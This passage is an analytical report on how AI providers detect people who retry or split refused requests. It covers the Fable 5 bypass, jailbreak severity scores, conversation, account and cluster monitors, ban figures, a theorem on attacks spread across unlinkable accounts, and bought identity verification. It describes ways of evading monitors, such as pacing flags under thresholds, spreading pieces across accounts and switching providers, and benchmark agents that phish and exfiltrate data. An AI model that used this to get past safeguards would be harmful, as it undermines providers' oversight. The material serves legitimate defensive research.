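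All these tests therefore measured only the classifiers and the model, not the rest of the deployment. Monitoring and bans would make attacks harder for most attackers than they were for the testers. An attacker with a steady supply of new accounts would be in much the same position as the testers, except that each new account might take time and money to set up.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

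In June 2026, a reported bypass led to Claude Fable 5 going offline for almost three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released the model on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defense partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

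After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on both models on June 12. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals immediately, and because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It says Amazon's method reached only this "safety margin". Every less capable model that Anthropic tested on writing the exploit code could do it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the same vulnerabilities.

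Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion. The comparison does show that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that other models wouldn't, but it leaves open whether the same method would have worked for more dangerous tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

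The 99% figure doesn't show how well the block works against resampling, because it doesn't show whether the classifier misses the same requests every time. Anthropic says the answers in the few remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If so, even a successful retry would be of little use. The figure also covers only a technique that Anthropic knew about and had trained the classifier to recognize.

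Anthropic sorts the cyber requests that Fable 5's safeguards classify as sensitive into ones that it allows, monitors or blocks, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. When the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scoring system that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. It scores successful jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards on four factors, as Kumari, in *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, describes:

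| Factor | What the score measures |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | What new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks |
| Capability scope | How broad or powerful that capability is |
| Ease of deployment | How easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice |
| Ease of discovery | How easily other people can find and reproduce it |

The scores are meant to help developers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and asked for public comments by December 21, 2026.

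Anthropic's draft scored jailbreaks partly on "ease of weaponization". A jailbreak scored high on this factor if it worked on the first or second try, and low if it needed a lot of skilled prompting and many retries. Needing many retries makes a jailbreak less useful when retries are slow or risky. But if a program can resend a request automatically, a jailbreak that works 1% of the time may be almost as useful as one that works every time. How much retries should lower the score therefore depends on whether the provider limits or detects repeated attempts.

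The framework rates individual jailbreaks after someone has found them. It doesn't measure how often a classifier misses an attack or how long it takes to find a new jailbreak, so it can't replace red teaming. Version 1.0 also covers only cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's bounty programs have focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A common severity scale could help outside researchers get their findings taken seriously. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, draws on his experience as head of FAR.AI. He reports that developers listen to his organization but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. An agreed score might settle some disputes about severity, but developers could still decide when to fix the problem.

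## What can conversation and account monitoring see that a single check cannot?

Conversation and account monitoring can detect repeated attempts to get around a refusal. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time treats the fiftieth attempt at a forbidden request like the first. A provider that keeps a record can use the 49 earlier failures as evidence and restrict or ban the account before an attempt succeeds. The red-teaming challenges did not include this defense.

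The record can cover the current conversation, one account over time or a group of accounts. A user can leave a conversation's history behind by starting a new conversation, but has to open a new account to escape the account's history.

### How repeated flags become evidence

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate requests, which is the share of all traffic that Anthropic's production-grade system would have refused. Someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests should then expect half a flag. If every request has the same independent chance of a flag, the chance of exactly k flags is about

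e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k ÷ k!.

The table adds up these chances for ten million accounts that each send 1,000 legitimate requests.

| False flags | Share of accounts | Accounts among ten million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 39% | 3.9 million |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 144,000 |
| 5 or more | 0.017% | 1,700 |
| 8 or more | 0.000006% | fewer than 1 |

A single flag is almost no evidence that a user is misusing the system, but a legitimate user is very unlikely to collect eight by chance. If the classifier flags a request 98% of the time, someone who keeps resending it will usually collect eight flags in eight or nine attempts.

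A threshold of five would still give the provider a poor list of suspects if attackers are rare. Suppose another 100 accounts belong to people resampling forbidden requests, and all of them pass the threshold. Only about 1 in 18 accounts on the list would belong to an attacker. With a threshold of eight, nearly all the accounts on the list would belong to attackers, provided that the attackers kept going long enough to pass it.

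The count also needs a time limit. Someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests every month should expect six false flags in a year, and has a 71% chance of reaching five. If the provider counts each month separately, however, a patient attacker can make four flagged attempts a month without reaching five. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, that attacker has a 4.7% chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

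### Legitimate users who collect many flags

False flags are more likely to fall on people whose work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect, such as virologists and security testers. The table leaves out this difference and assumes that false flags fall on everyone equally.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a virologist's requests. Over 1,000 requests, the virologist should expect ten flags and has a 97% chance of at least five. If 10,000 of the ten million users were like this, about 9,700 of them would reach the threshold, compared with 1,700 users who reach it by chance. The overall false-positive rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.051%, so a provider that watched the average wouldn't notice the problem. Raising the threshold to eight would clear nearly all of the users flagged by chance but only about a fifth of those like the virologist.

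OpenAI invites life sciences organizations to apply for a less restricted version of its service, which should reduce the problem for those it approves.

A single task can also cause many flags. If a security tester loads a file of malicious code and the classifier rereads the whole conversation at every turn, that file may cause twenty flags in twenty turns. The provider could count each flagged conversation once, but then an attacker's twenty attempts in one conversation would also count once.

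The provider can learn more from the content of the flagged requests than from their number. A virologist's flagged requests will usually concern different questions, while someone who is resampling keeps returning to the same question.

Researchers first looked for this kind of repetition to protect image classifiers. An attacker who can only submit images and read the results may need to send many slightly altered copies of a picture to find one that the classifier mislabels. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed comparing each new image with a sliding window of earlier ones to detect a run of near copies. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and notes that later systems compared images faster by using compact fingerprints, but that an attack designed to adapt to such defenses still beat one of the newer ones. Text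 is harder to compare, as the errors of semantic caches show.

### Within one conversation

A provider needs little extra storage to monitor a conversation, because the model already receives the earlier messages along with each new one. A monitor can read the same messages, and the system can react before the next answer.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such reaction, response steering. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, for example, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that guides its answers. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from responding at all. A provider can also end the conversation, as OpenAI sometimes does in ChatGPT over concerns about violence, or continue it on a less capable model.

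*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much a monitor gains from reading the whole conversation. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In one part, users split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look harmless. In another, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for instance inside an email.

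The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations and measured the share of harmful transcripts each caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They also measured how often the first flag came within a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker, so a first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 counts as timely.

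The table gives results for four monitors on the split tasks, all run on Google's open model Gemma 4.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts caught | First flag within the harm window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message, without the history | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the history | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotes that a model extracts from the history | 93% | 50% |

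Reading the history cut the share of missed transcripts from 22% to between 4% and 7%. The low figures in the last column reflect mistimed flags, nearly all of which came early, before the agent had committed to anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as failures because they interrupt the agent during preparatory steps, but blocking the agent at that point would still prevent the harm.

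The benchmark also includes 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses to go along with the harmful goal. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. The rate depended on the model running the monitor, and a few models fell outside this range. The researchers treat these flags as mistakes because the agent did no harm. But a provider trying to detect resampling needs to record refused requests, and monitors within this range missed more than half of them.

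The 10% limit on false positives is far too loose for automatic bans. At that rate, an ordinary user would be flagged about five times in 50 conversations. The results may also be somewhat optimistic. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and the researchers chose the thresholds for the timing measure on the same transcripts they used to test it. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

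Account records can also mislead when a conversation is flagged because of malicious instructions in an email. The user didn't write those instructions, so the flag may be no evidence of the user's intentions.

### One account over time

An account's full history is often too long for a classifier to read at once, so the provider has to choose what to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing on Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, their set of tasks for testing defenses that remember earlier requests.

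The researchers built the new benchmark because leading models answered nearly every question in a widely used misuse test without refusing, so that test couldn't be used to check whether monitors catch forbidden requests. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of multiple-choice biology questions and kept 50 that a safety-trained model refused, that weaker open models usually got wrong, and that several strong models answered the same way. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

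Asking GPT-5 the biology questions directly produced the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting each question into harmless-looking parts raised it to 50.6%. Each method could use at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question.

For the monitoring test, the researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The harmless users asked questions on similar subjects that models answer freely, so they resembled the virologist more than an average customer. The harmful users mixed forbidden and harmless prompts in different proportions.

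One monitor read only a user's latest prompts, fewer than 100. A user could defeat it by following harmful prompts with enough harmless ones. The other monitor scored every prompt and kept the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history, so harmless prompts with low scores couldn't displace them.

The paper reports AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On split tasks, a monitor based on Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 when it judged single prompts and 0.86 when it read the 30 saved prompts. Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on these attacks, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The saved prompts therefore seem to help most when the model reading them is good at connecting separate pieces of evidence.

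The researchers don't report a catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so the results don't show how many attackers a provider could catch without restricting too many legitimate users. They did find that mixing in harmless prompts considerably raised false positives for every monitor.

Resampling should be easier to detect than a split task, because the user asks for the forbidden answer itself in each retry. After training, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.89 on single jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on single parts of split tasks.

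To monitor possible cyber misuse and Claude's use of computers, Anthropic summarizes an account's individual interactions, not just its most suspicious prompts, and then analyzes the summaries together. This can reveal activity that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign.

### From a flag to a ban

Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company handles misuse of OpenAI's models by customers of its Azure cloud service. Its software looks for patterns in a customer's traffic, including how often classifiers detect harmful content and how severe it is. Authorized employees may then review the flagged prompts and answers. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't act, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. It skips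 the human review for customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring".

This process monitors the customer's Azure resource as a whole, which may serve thousands of people. A separate feature gives each person an abuse score, which Microsoft calculates as a weighted combination of results from small classifiers and language models. This feature works only if the customer attaches a user label to each request.

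OpenAI's identifier for end users has a similar weakness because OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it, and it doesn't carry over automatically between sessions or APIs. If a developer sends different values for the same person, that person's failed attempts will appear to come from several people.

OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the reasons for a warning, so a user can receive one without getting a harmful answer. Further violations can lead to more restrictions or permanent deactivation. OpenAI also considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has repeated it.

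OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes human review in cases that may involve violence. Reviewers look at the context of the flagged activity because automated systems may not fully capture a user's intent. They can dismiss the case or pass it on for more detailed review. If they find an offense that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

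Anthropic's published steps are less specific. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may issue warnings or, in severe cases, terminate the account.

### Across groups of accounts

Monitoring accounts as a group can connect attempts that look unremarkable in each account's own history. Anthropic uses a tool that sorts conversations into broad topics, and its investigators look for unusual spikes in account activity. They also compare their findings with outside sources such as industry reports and hacker forums.

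Investigations like these often take place after the fact. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a system that does some of the same work while the requests are still arriving. It has four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, taking into account the conversation so far.
2. The system turns the request and its conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centers of existing clusters, which contain similar requests from all accounts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
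3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If enough of them have fairly high scores and the total passes a threshold, the cluster needs review. A high score on the new request alone can also trigger a review.
4. A language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

Comparing each request with the cluster centers takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, the system added almost no delay beyond the ordinary monitor's.

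The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each split across several accounts, among ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the group monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

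With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the group monitor caught 66% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same rate. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 85% at a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The ordinary monitor had to refuse a request in 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many. Overall, the group monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier.

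Despite these gains, both kinds of monitor refused harmless conversations far too often for a large service. A wrongful refusal rate of 1.5% would mean about 150,000 wrongful refusals in ten million harmless conversations. Group monitoring's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and a commercial provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

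The most relevant result for resampling came from a separate exercise in which six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but additional text in the same conversation made little difference once that conversation was several thousand tokens long.

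The testers also found that changes in vocabulary could spread one attack over several clusters and delay its review, so the researchers let a request belong to several related clusters at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters' memory too long and caused false positives, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

Removing duplicate requests makes sense for split tasks, because each part is different. But it could discard useful evidence of resampling, since fifty copies of a forbidden request would look the same as one. A provider could avoid this by keeping one copy and recording how many times it arrived.

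A cluster of similar requests doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts that sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests what happens when identical traffic could come from either one coordinated group or several independent users. The next section covers this problem.

### Blocking in time and detecting afterward

Real-time blocking acts before the user gets the answer. Account reviews and investigations often finish afterward, so how much they help depends on what the user can do in the meantime.

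Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the classifier flags every attempt that fails. If the provider automatically suspends the account at the fifth flag, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer first. If the fifth flag only puts the account in a queue for human review, and the attacker makes 1,000 more attempts before anyone looks at it, the chance rises to 63%. Temporarily suspending the account during the review keeps the chance at about 0.5%, but locks out the virologist until a reviewer clears the account. OpenAI usually allows organizations seven days after a warning and relies on its other safeguards to stop harmful answers during that time.

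Classifiers may never flag the successful attempt, since the harmful answer got through because they missed it. But the failed attempts before it can still lead a reviewer to the account and then to the harmful answer. The provider can then see which wording worked and train the classifier to recognize it.

A ban at that point stops a novice who needs many more answers from getting them through the same account, but it can't take back the answer already given. If one answer was enough, the ban achieves little, though the investigation may still be useful, for example if the provider refers the case to the police.

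An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows the value and limits of late detection. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and split the work into tasks that looked defensive. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues recount that Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic then banned the accounts, which cut off further help but couldn't undo what the attackers had already done.

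### What ban counts measure

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. Anthropic (2025) covers late 2024, and the company's August 2025 update covers the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2025, the appeal figures come from Anthropic, and the number of bans comes from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article that quotes the company's page. Anthropic (2026) gives the latest figures.

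| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the figures don't show why. Anthropic may have had more users, more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. When explaining the figures in the two earlier reports, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but it now also lists violations of its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude. A ban may therefore have nothing to do with a harmful request, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans followed repeated attempts to get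 around a refusal.

The figures count accounts, so one person who opens fifty accounts and loses them all adds fifty to the total. A high number could mean that bans are removing many attackers, or that the same attackers keep coming back.

The appeals don't show what share of bans were mistaken either. In each period, the number of people who appealed was only about 3% to 5% of the number banned. Wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than people who knowingly broke the rules, which would make the success rate of appeals too high as an estimate for all bans. But many wrongly banned users may not bother to appeal, and reviewers may reject some valid appeals. The rise in the success rate from 3% to 11% suggests that a larger share of contested bans were mistakes in 2026, unless Anthropic became more lenient in its reviews.

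## What happens when retries come from accounts that cannot be linked?

Limits and bans on individual accounts do much less to stop repeated attempts when the provider can't link the accounts behind them. A classifier can still refuse an openly harmful request, whichever account sends it. A harmful task is harder to stop when someone splits it into requests that are each permissible. To block those requests, the provider may have to block legitimate users who ask for the same things.

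*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by Bowen Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, proves a limit on how well any provider can do when it cannot link accounts, and tests ten policies against that limit.

### Who asks and who collects the answers

Suppose a harmful program needs three ordinary functions, A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for one of them. The accounts may belong to three programmers with unrelated projects, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The requests, accounts, timing and model's answers can be identical in both cases, so studying the answers more closely doesn't help distinguish them.

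Sun and colleagues distinguish between a "linkable group", which is a set of requests that the provider can connect through accounts, timing, routing or other metadata, and an "access coalition", which is a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them. One coalition may use many linkable groups, and one group may serve many coalitions.

Resellers already create a mismatch between accounts and people. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service with about 880 users that sends each request through one of a pool of accounts. Anthropic sees the pool's accounts, each of which may carry many people's requests, and one person's requests may be spread across several of them.

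### The best a provider could do

The theorem gives the provider every advantage except knowledge of who pools the answers. The provider sees all past requests, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which piece of a harmful task each answer would supply. The result is therefore an upper limit on what real defenses can achieve under these assumptions:

- Legitimate users ask for the same pieces as the attacker, and nothing the provider can see distinguishes their requests, even after blocks and retries.
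- The attacker needs every piece, has no other way to complete the task, and can't reuse a piece from a different task.
- Legitimate requests arrive at a steady rate. Legitimate users also retry when blocked, up to the same limit as the attacker.
- The provider knows how popular each piece is among legitimate users.

Under these conditions, the lowest attack success rate the provider can guarantee across all the tasks is

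1 − b/(d(R − (R − 1)b)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here b is the share of matching legitimate requests that the provider blocks, and R is the number of attempts allowed for each piece. To find d, take the least requested piece of each harmful task and add up those pieces' shares of the matching legitimate traffic.

Suppose there are two harmful tasks. The pieces of one make up 2% and 38% of the matching traffic, and the pieces of the other make up 3% and 57%. Then d is 2% + 3%, or 0.05. If everyone gets one attempt, the provider can stop both attacks by blocking all requests for the two rarest pieces, which also blocks 5% of matching legitimate requests. If it is willing to block only 1% (b = 0.01), it can block those requests only a fifth of the time, at random, so 80% of attacks succeed.

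Retries use up the provider's allowance faster. With R = 5, a legitimate user who wants a blocked piece produces five blocked requests instead of one. To stay within its allowance, the provider can then block the rare pieces only about 4% of the time, and 96% of attacks succeed.

| Attempts allowed per piece | Attack success, counting every blocked request | Attack success, counting each blocked user once |
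| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 96% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 80% |

The last column uses a second formula from the paper, 1 − f/d, where f is the share of legitimate users whose attempts all fail (1% here). This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so the rise from 80% to 96% comes from how the provider counts its mistakes, not from the attacker getting luckier. Counting each user once seems the better measure of harm to users, since someone blocked five times has still lost only one piece of work. But an 80% success rate for the attacker is a poor result for the provider under either measure.

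Retries give the attacker more chances when the provider's verdict varies between attempts. If each attempt at a piece independently succeeds with probability r, the chance of getting that piece within n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance of collecting every piece is the product of these probabilities. With three pieces and r = 50%, that chance rises from 12.5% with one attempt per piece to 91% with five. The only way to keep it from approaching 100% as attempts increase is to block at least one piece every time, which also denies that piece to every legitimate user the provider can't distinguish from the attacker.

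### Why recognizable customers make defense possible

The provider can block fewer legitimate users if it can recognize them. Suppose the same established customers keep asking for a certain function, while the attacker uses new accounts. The provider can allow the function for established customers and block it for new accounts, so the only legitimate users it blocks are new ones.

Sun and colleagues used their data to calculate how many legitimate requests a defense would have to block to stop every attack when nobody can retry. It would have to block 17.54% of matching legitimate requests if every legitimate user arrived through a new account, but only about 0.80% if all legitimate requests for a function came from one stable, recognizable group. Real customers presumably fall somewhere between the two. In 800 random arrangements, a rule that targeted new accounts and blocked 1% of matching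 requests let a median of 80% of attacks succeed.

Retries erode this advantage. Even with the stable groups, a provider limited to blocking 1% of matching requests would let 37% of attacks succeed at two attempts and 92% at sixteen. These figures again count every blocked request. Counting each user once would keep attack success at zero, as long as the provider kept blocking a new account each time that account retried. But a rule that blocks only an account's first request fails as soon as the attacker asks again from the same account. A patient attacker could also keep accounts until they look established.

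The attacker also learns more from a block than the provider does. After a block, the attacker knows to try something else, but the provider can't tell whether it stopped an attack or a legitimate user. In simulations, an attacker who always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47%. A standard learning algorithm whose only feedback was whether its own requests got through reached 99%.

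### Ten policies on real tasks

For the experiment, the researchers generated small cybersecurity programming tasks that run only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and the attacker's own model, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed, couldn't do it alone. The protected service also had to answer each piece of the task when asked separately, and the combined answers had to pass automatic tests.

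Of 491 tasks, 262 qualified. The researchers kept the 91 that had at least ten matching legitimate requests for every piece. These tasks had 365 pieces and 11,393 matching requests in total. Language models wrote the requests by putting the same function into an innocent setting, so they show what legitimate users could ask but not how many do.

The ten policies ranged from no defense at all to one given exact information about which piece each request would supply. A policy counted as usable if it blocked at most 1% of matching legitimate requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. On held-out tasks similar to those in the training data, the best usable policy let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

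The researchers then tried 23 more tasks from 11 families that the policies had not encountered. The table shows some of the results for the case where matching legitimate requests were most common and the attacker used a new account for every request.

| Policy | Matching legitimate requests blocked | Success at 1 attempt | At 2 | At 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety classifier that reads only the current request | 0.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
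| Model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 1.3% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching against a list of known pieces | 5.5% | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| Model that reads a running summary of related requests | 16.3% | 37.9% | 52.1% | 67.9% |
| Exact record of pieces, kept for each account | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the classifier and the exact record stayed within the limits. Every usable policy, including those not shown, let at least 99% of attacks succeed with one attempt and all of them with two.

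These results probably understate what a large provider could do. The language models that judged the requests had only 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the matching legitimate requests, those characters contained background text, and the question came later.

The exact record is better evidence because it contains no errors about what a request supplies. A single exact record for all accounts stopped every attack, but it also blocked 22% of matching legitimate requests on the familiar tasks and 25% on the new ones. A reference policy that also knew who was pooling the answers stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate users. A better classifier would therefore solve only part of the problem.

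Whether 25% is too much depends on what the provider compares it with. In one simulation, matching requests made up only 0.061% of legitimate traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of the total. That is less than a third of the share that Anthropic's production classifiers would have refused. Sun and colleagues reject this comparison because counting unrelated traffic lowers the percentage for any policy without helping the people it blocks. A provider might still accept blocking a quarter of matching legitimate requests for a few extremely dangerous tasks, but it would need a list of those tasks and a reliable way to recognize their pieces.

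Brown and colleagues found that a group monitor caught more split attacks than an ordinary one. This more encouraging result is compatible with the theorem because they hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, not among requests for the same pieces. When few legitimate users want what the attacker wants, the provider can block those requests without affecting many people. The newer experiment also supports this. With just one matching legitimate request for each attack request, the best usable policy held attack success to 40% at one attempt, though it rose to 84% at five.

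### One harmful request from many accounts

The theorem doesn't apply to a single openly harmful request that someone sends repeatedly. If no legitimate user needs detailed instructions for a nerve agent, d is zero for that request, and the provider can block it from every account without affecting legitimate users. The provider doesn't need to know whether one person or fifty sent it.

Classifiers miss some attempts, and new accounts give the user more chances to get through. In the earlier example, each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success and the provider suspends an account at the fifth flag. One account therefore gives the user about a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer, and 139 unlinkable accounts together give about a 50% chance. But if the classifier always returns the same result for the same request, a request that it blocks from one account will fail from all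 139.

A user the classifier keeps blocking may try splitting the task instead. This need not take much skill, since in the experiment the attacker's own model planned the split and combined the answers. But the tasks in that experiment were small programs that a computer could test automatically. Someone assembling instructions for a chemical weapon would have no such test, so it would be harder to tell whether the combined answer was right.

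### Checking identity

Sun and colleagues name several possible remedies but didn't test them, including payment, reputation, reliable links between identities, and limits on how people can use the answers. All of them give the provider information or control that the theorem assumes it lacks.

The most direct remedy is to verify who holds each account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that developers could vet people who want access to models with dual-use capabilities, much as banks must verify their customers' identities.

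OpenAI has a rule that would make accounts linkable if it covered everyone. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can use a government ID to verify only one account or organization, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. But OpenAI asks for verification only for certain products, features and models, and people who fail it keep the access they already had. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the original rule was looser, allowing one organization per ID every 90 days.

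Anthropic checks a government ID, and sometimes a live selfie, through a company called Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says this applies to "a few use cases" and doesn't mention a limit of one account per person. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that a spokesperson described these as cases with signs of fraud or abuse. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that from July 2026, Anthropic could also request ID from users who appealed after it flagged their accounts. A check that starts after suspicious activity can stop an account from making more attempts, but the user may already have made several.

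An ID check identifies the person who took it, who may not be the person using the account. Cheng reports in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* that resellers recruited people in Indonesia to open accounts and complete identity checks for buyers in China. One worker earned about $1 for an account, and a student who recruited about 20 others said each job paid about $3 in total. Some jobs ended when a face check failed.

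A similar trade exists in Russia, where middlemen charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to verify accounts with the documents of Central Asian workers. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude*, which relays this from a Telegram channel, adds that buyers may still lose their accounts. Most customers in both countries probably just want access to a service that isn't available there, but someone trying to get around a refusal could buy from the same sellers.

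### Making new accounts expensive

Identity checks can still help by raising the price of an account. If a verified account cost $50 on the gray market, the 139 accounts needed in the example of the repeated harmful request would cost about $7,000. The split attacks in the experiment needed an average of only 3.5 to 5.4 accounts per task, with up to five attempts allowed for each piece, so they would cost about $170 to $270. Expensive accounts are a better defense against resampling than against splitting. Charging for refused requests has little effect on a split task, because the provider answers most of the pieces.

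Providers can also link accounts without asking for ID. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that in one campaign it also found shared payment methods and synchronized timing. Anthropic detected the largest campaign while it was still running.

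This is Anthropic's own report of its success, but it suggests that seemingly separate accounts can often be linked when there are thousands of them. The campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, all aimed at a few capabilities. A person who needs four answers from four accounts leaves much less evidence for linking them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

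A provider can avoid the linking problem by limiting what users can do with the answers. For example, it could run generated code only in a restricted environment or give some tools only to approved users. This works even if the provider never learns who is pooling answers, but it can't control text that users have already copied.

### Trying another provider or an open model

A person can also take a refused request to another company. The new provider has no record of the earlier attempts, and its own model and classifiers may let the request through. In the biology test by Weidener and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini rarely refused the requests that seven other models refused every time, so a user refused by one model may need only one attempt on another.

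Identity checks at one company don't apply at others. When Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini had no such requirement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). A user can also split a task among companies so that none receives all the pieces. Pramod and colleagues describe the same problem for AI agents that pass parts of a task to different tools and outside agents.

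Companies can partly close this gap by sharing information. Anthropic says industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, and that it now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Such sharing can expose a large campaign, but stopping one person's retries would require companies to share much more detailed records about individual users, including many who had done nothing wrong.

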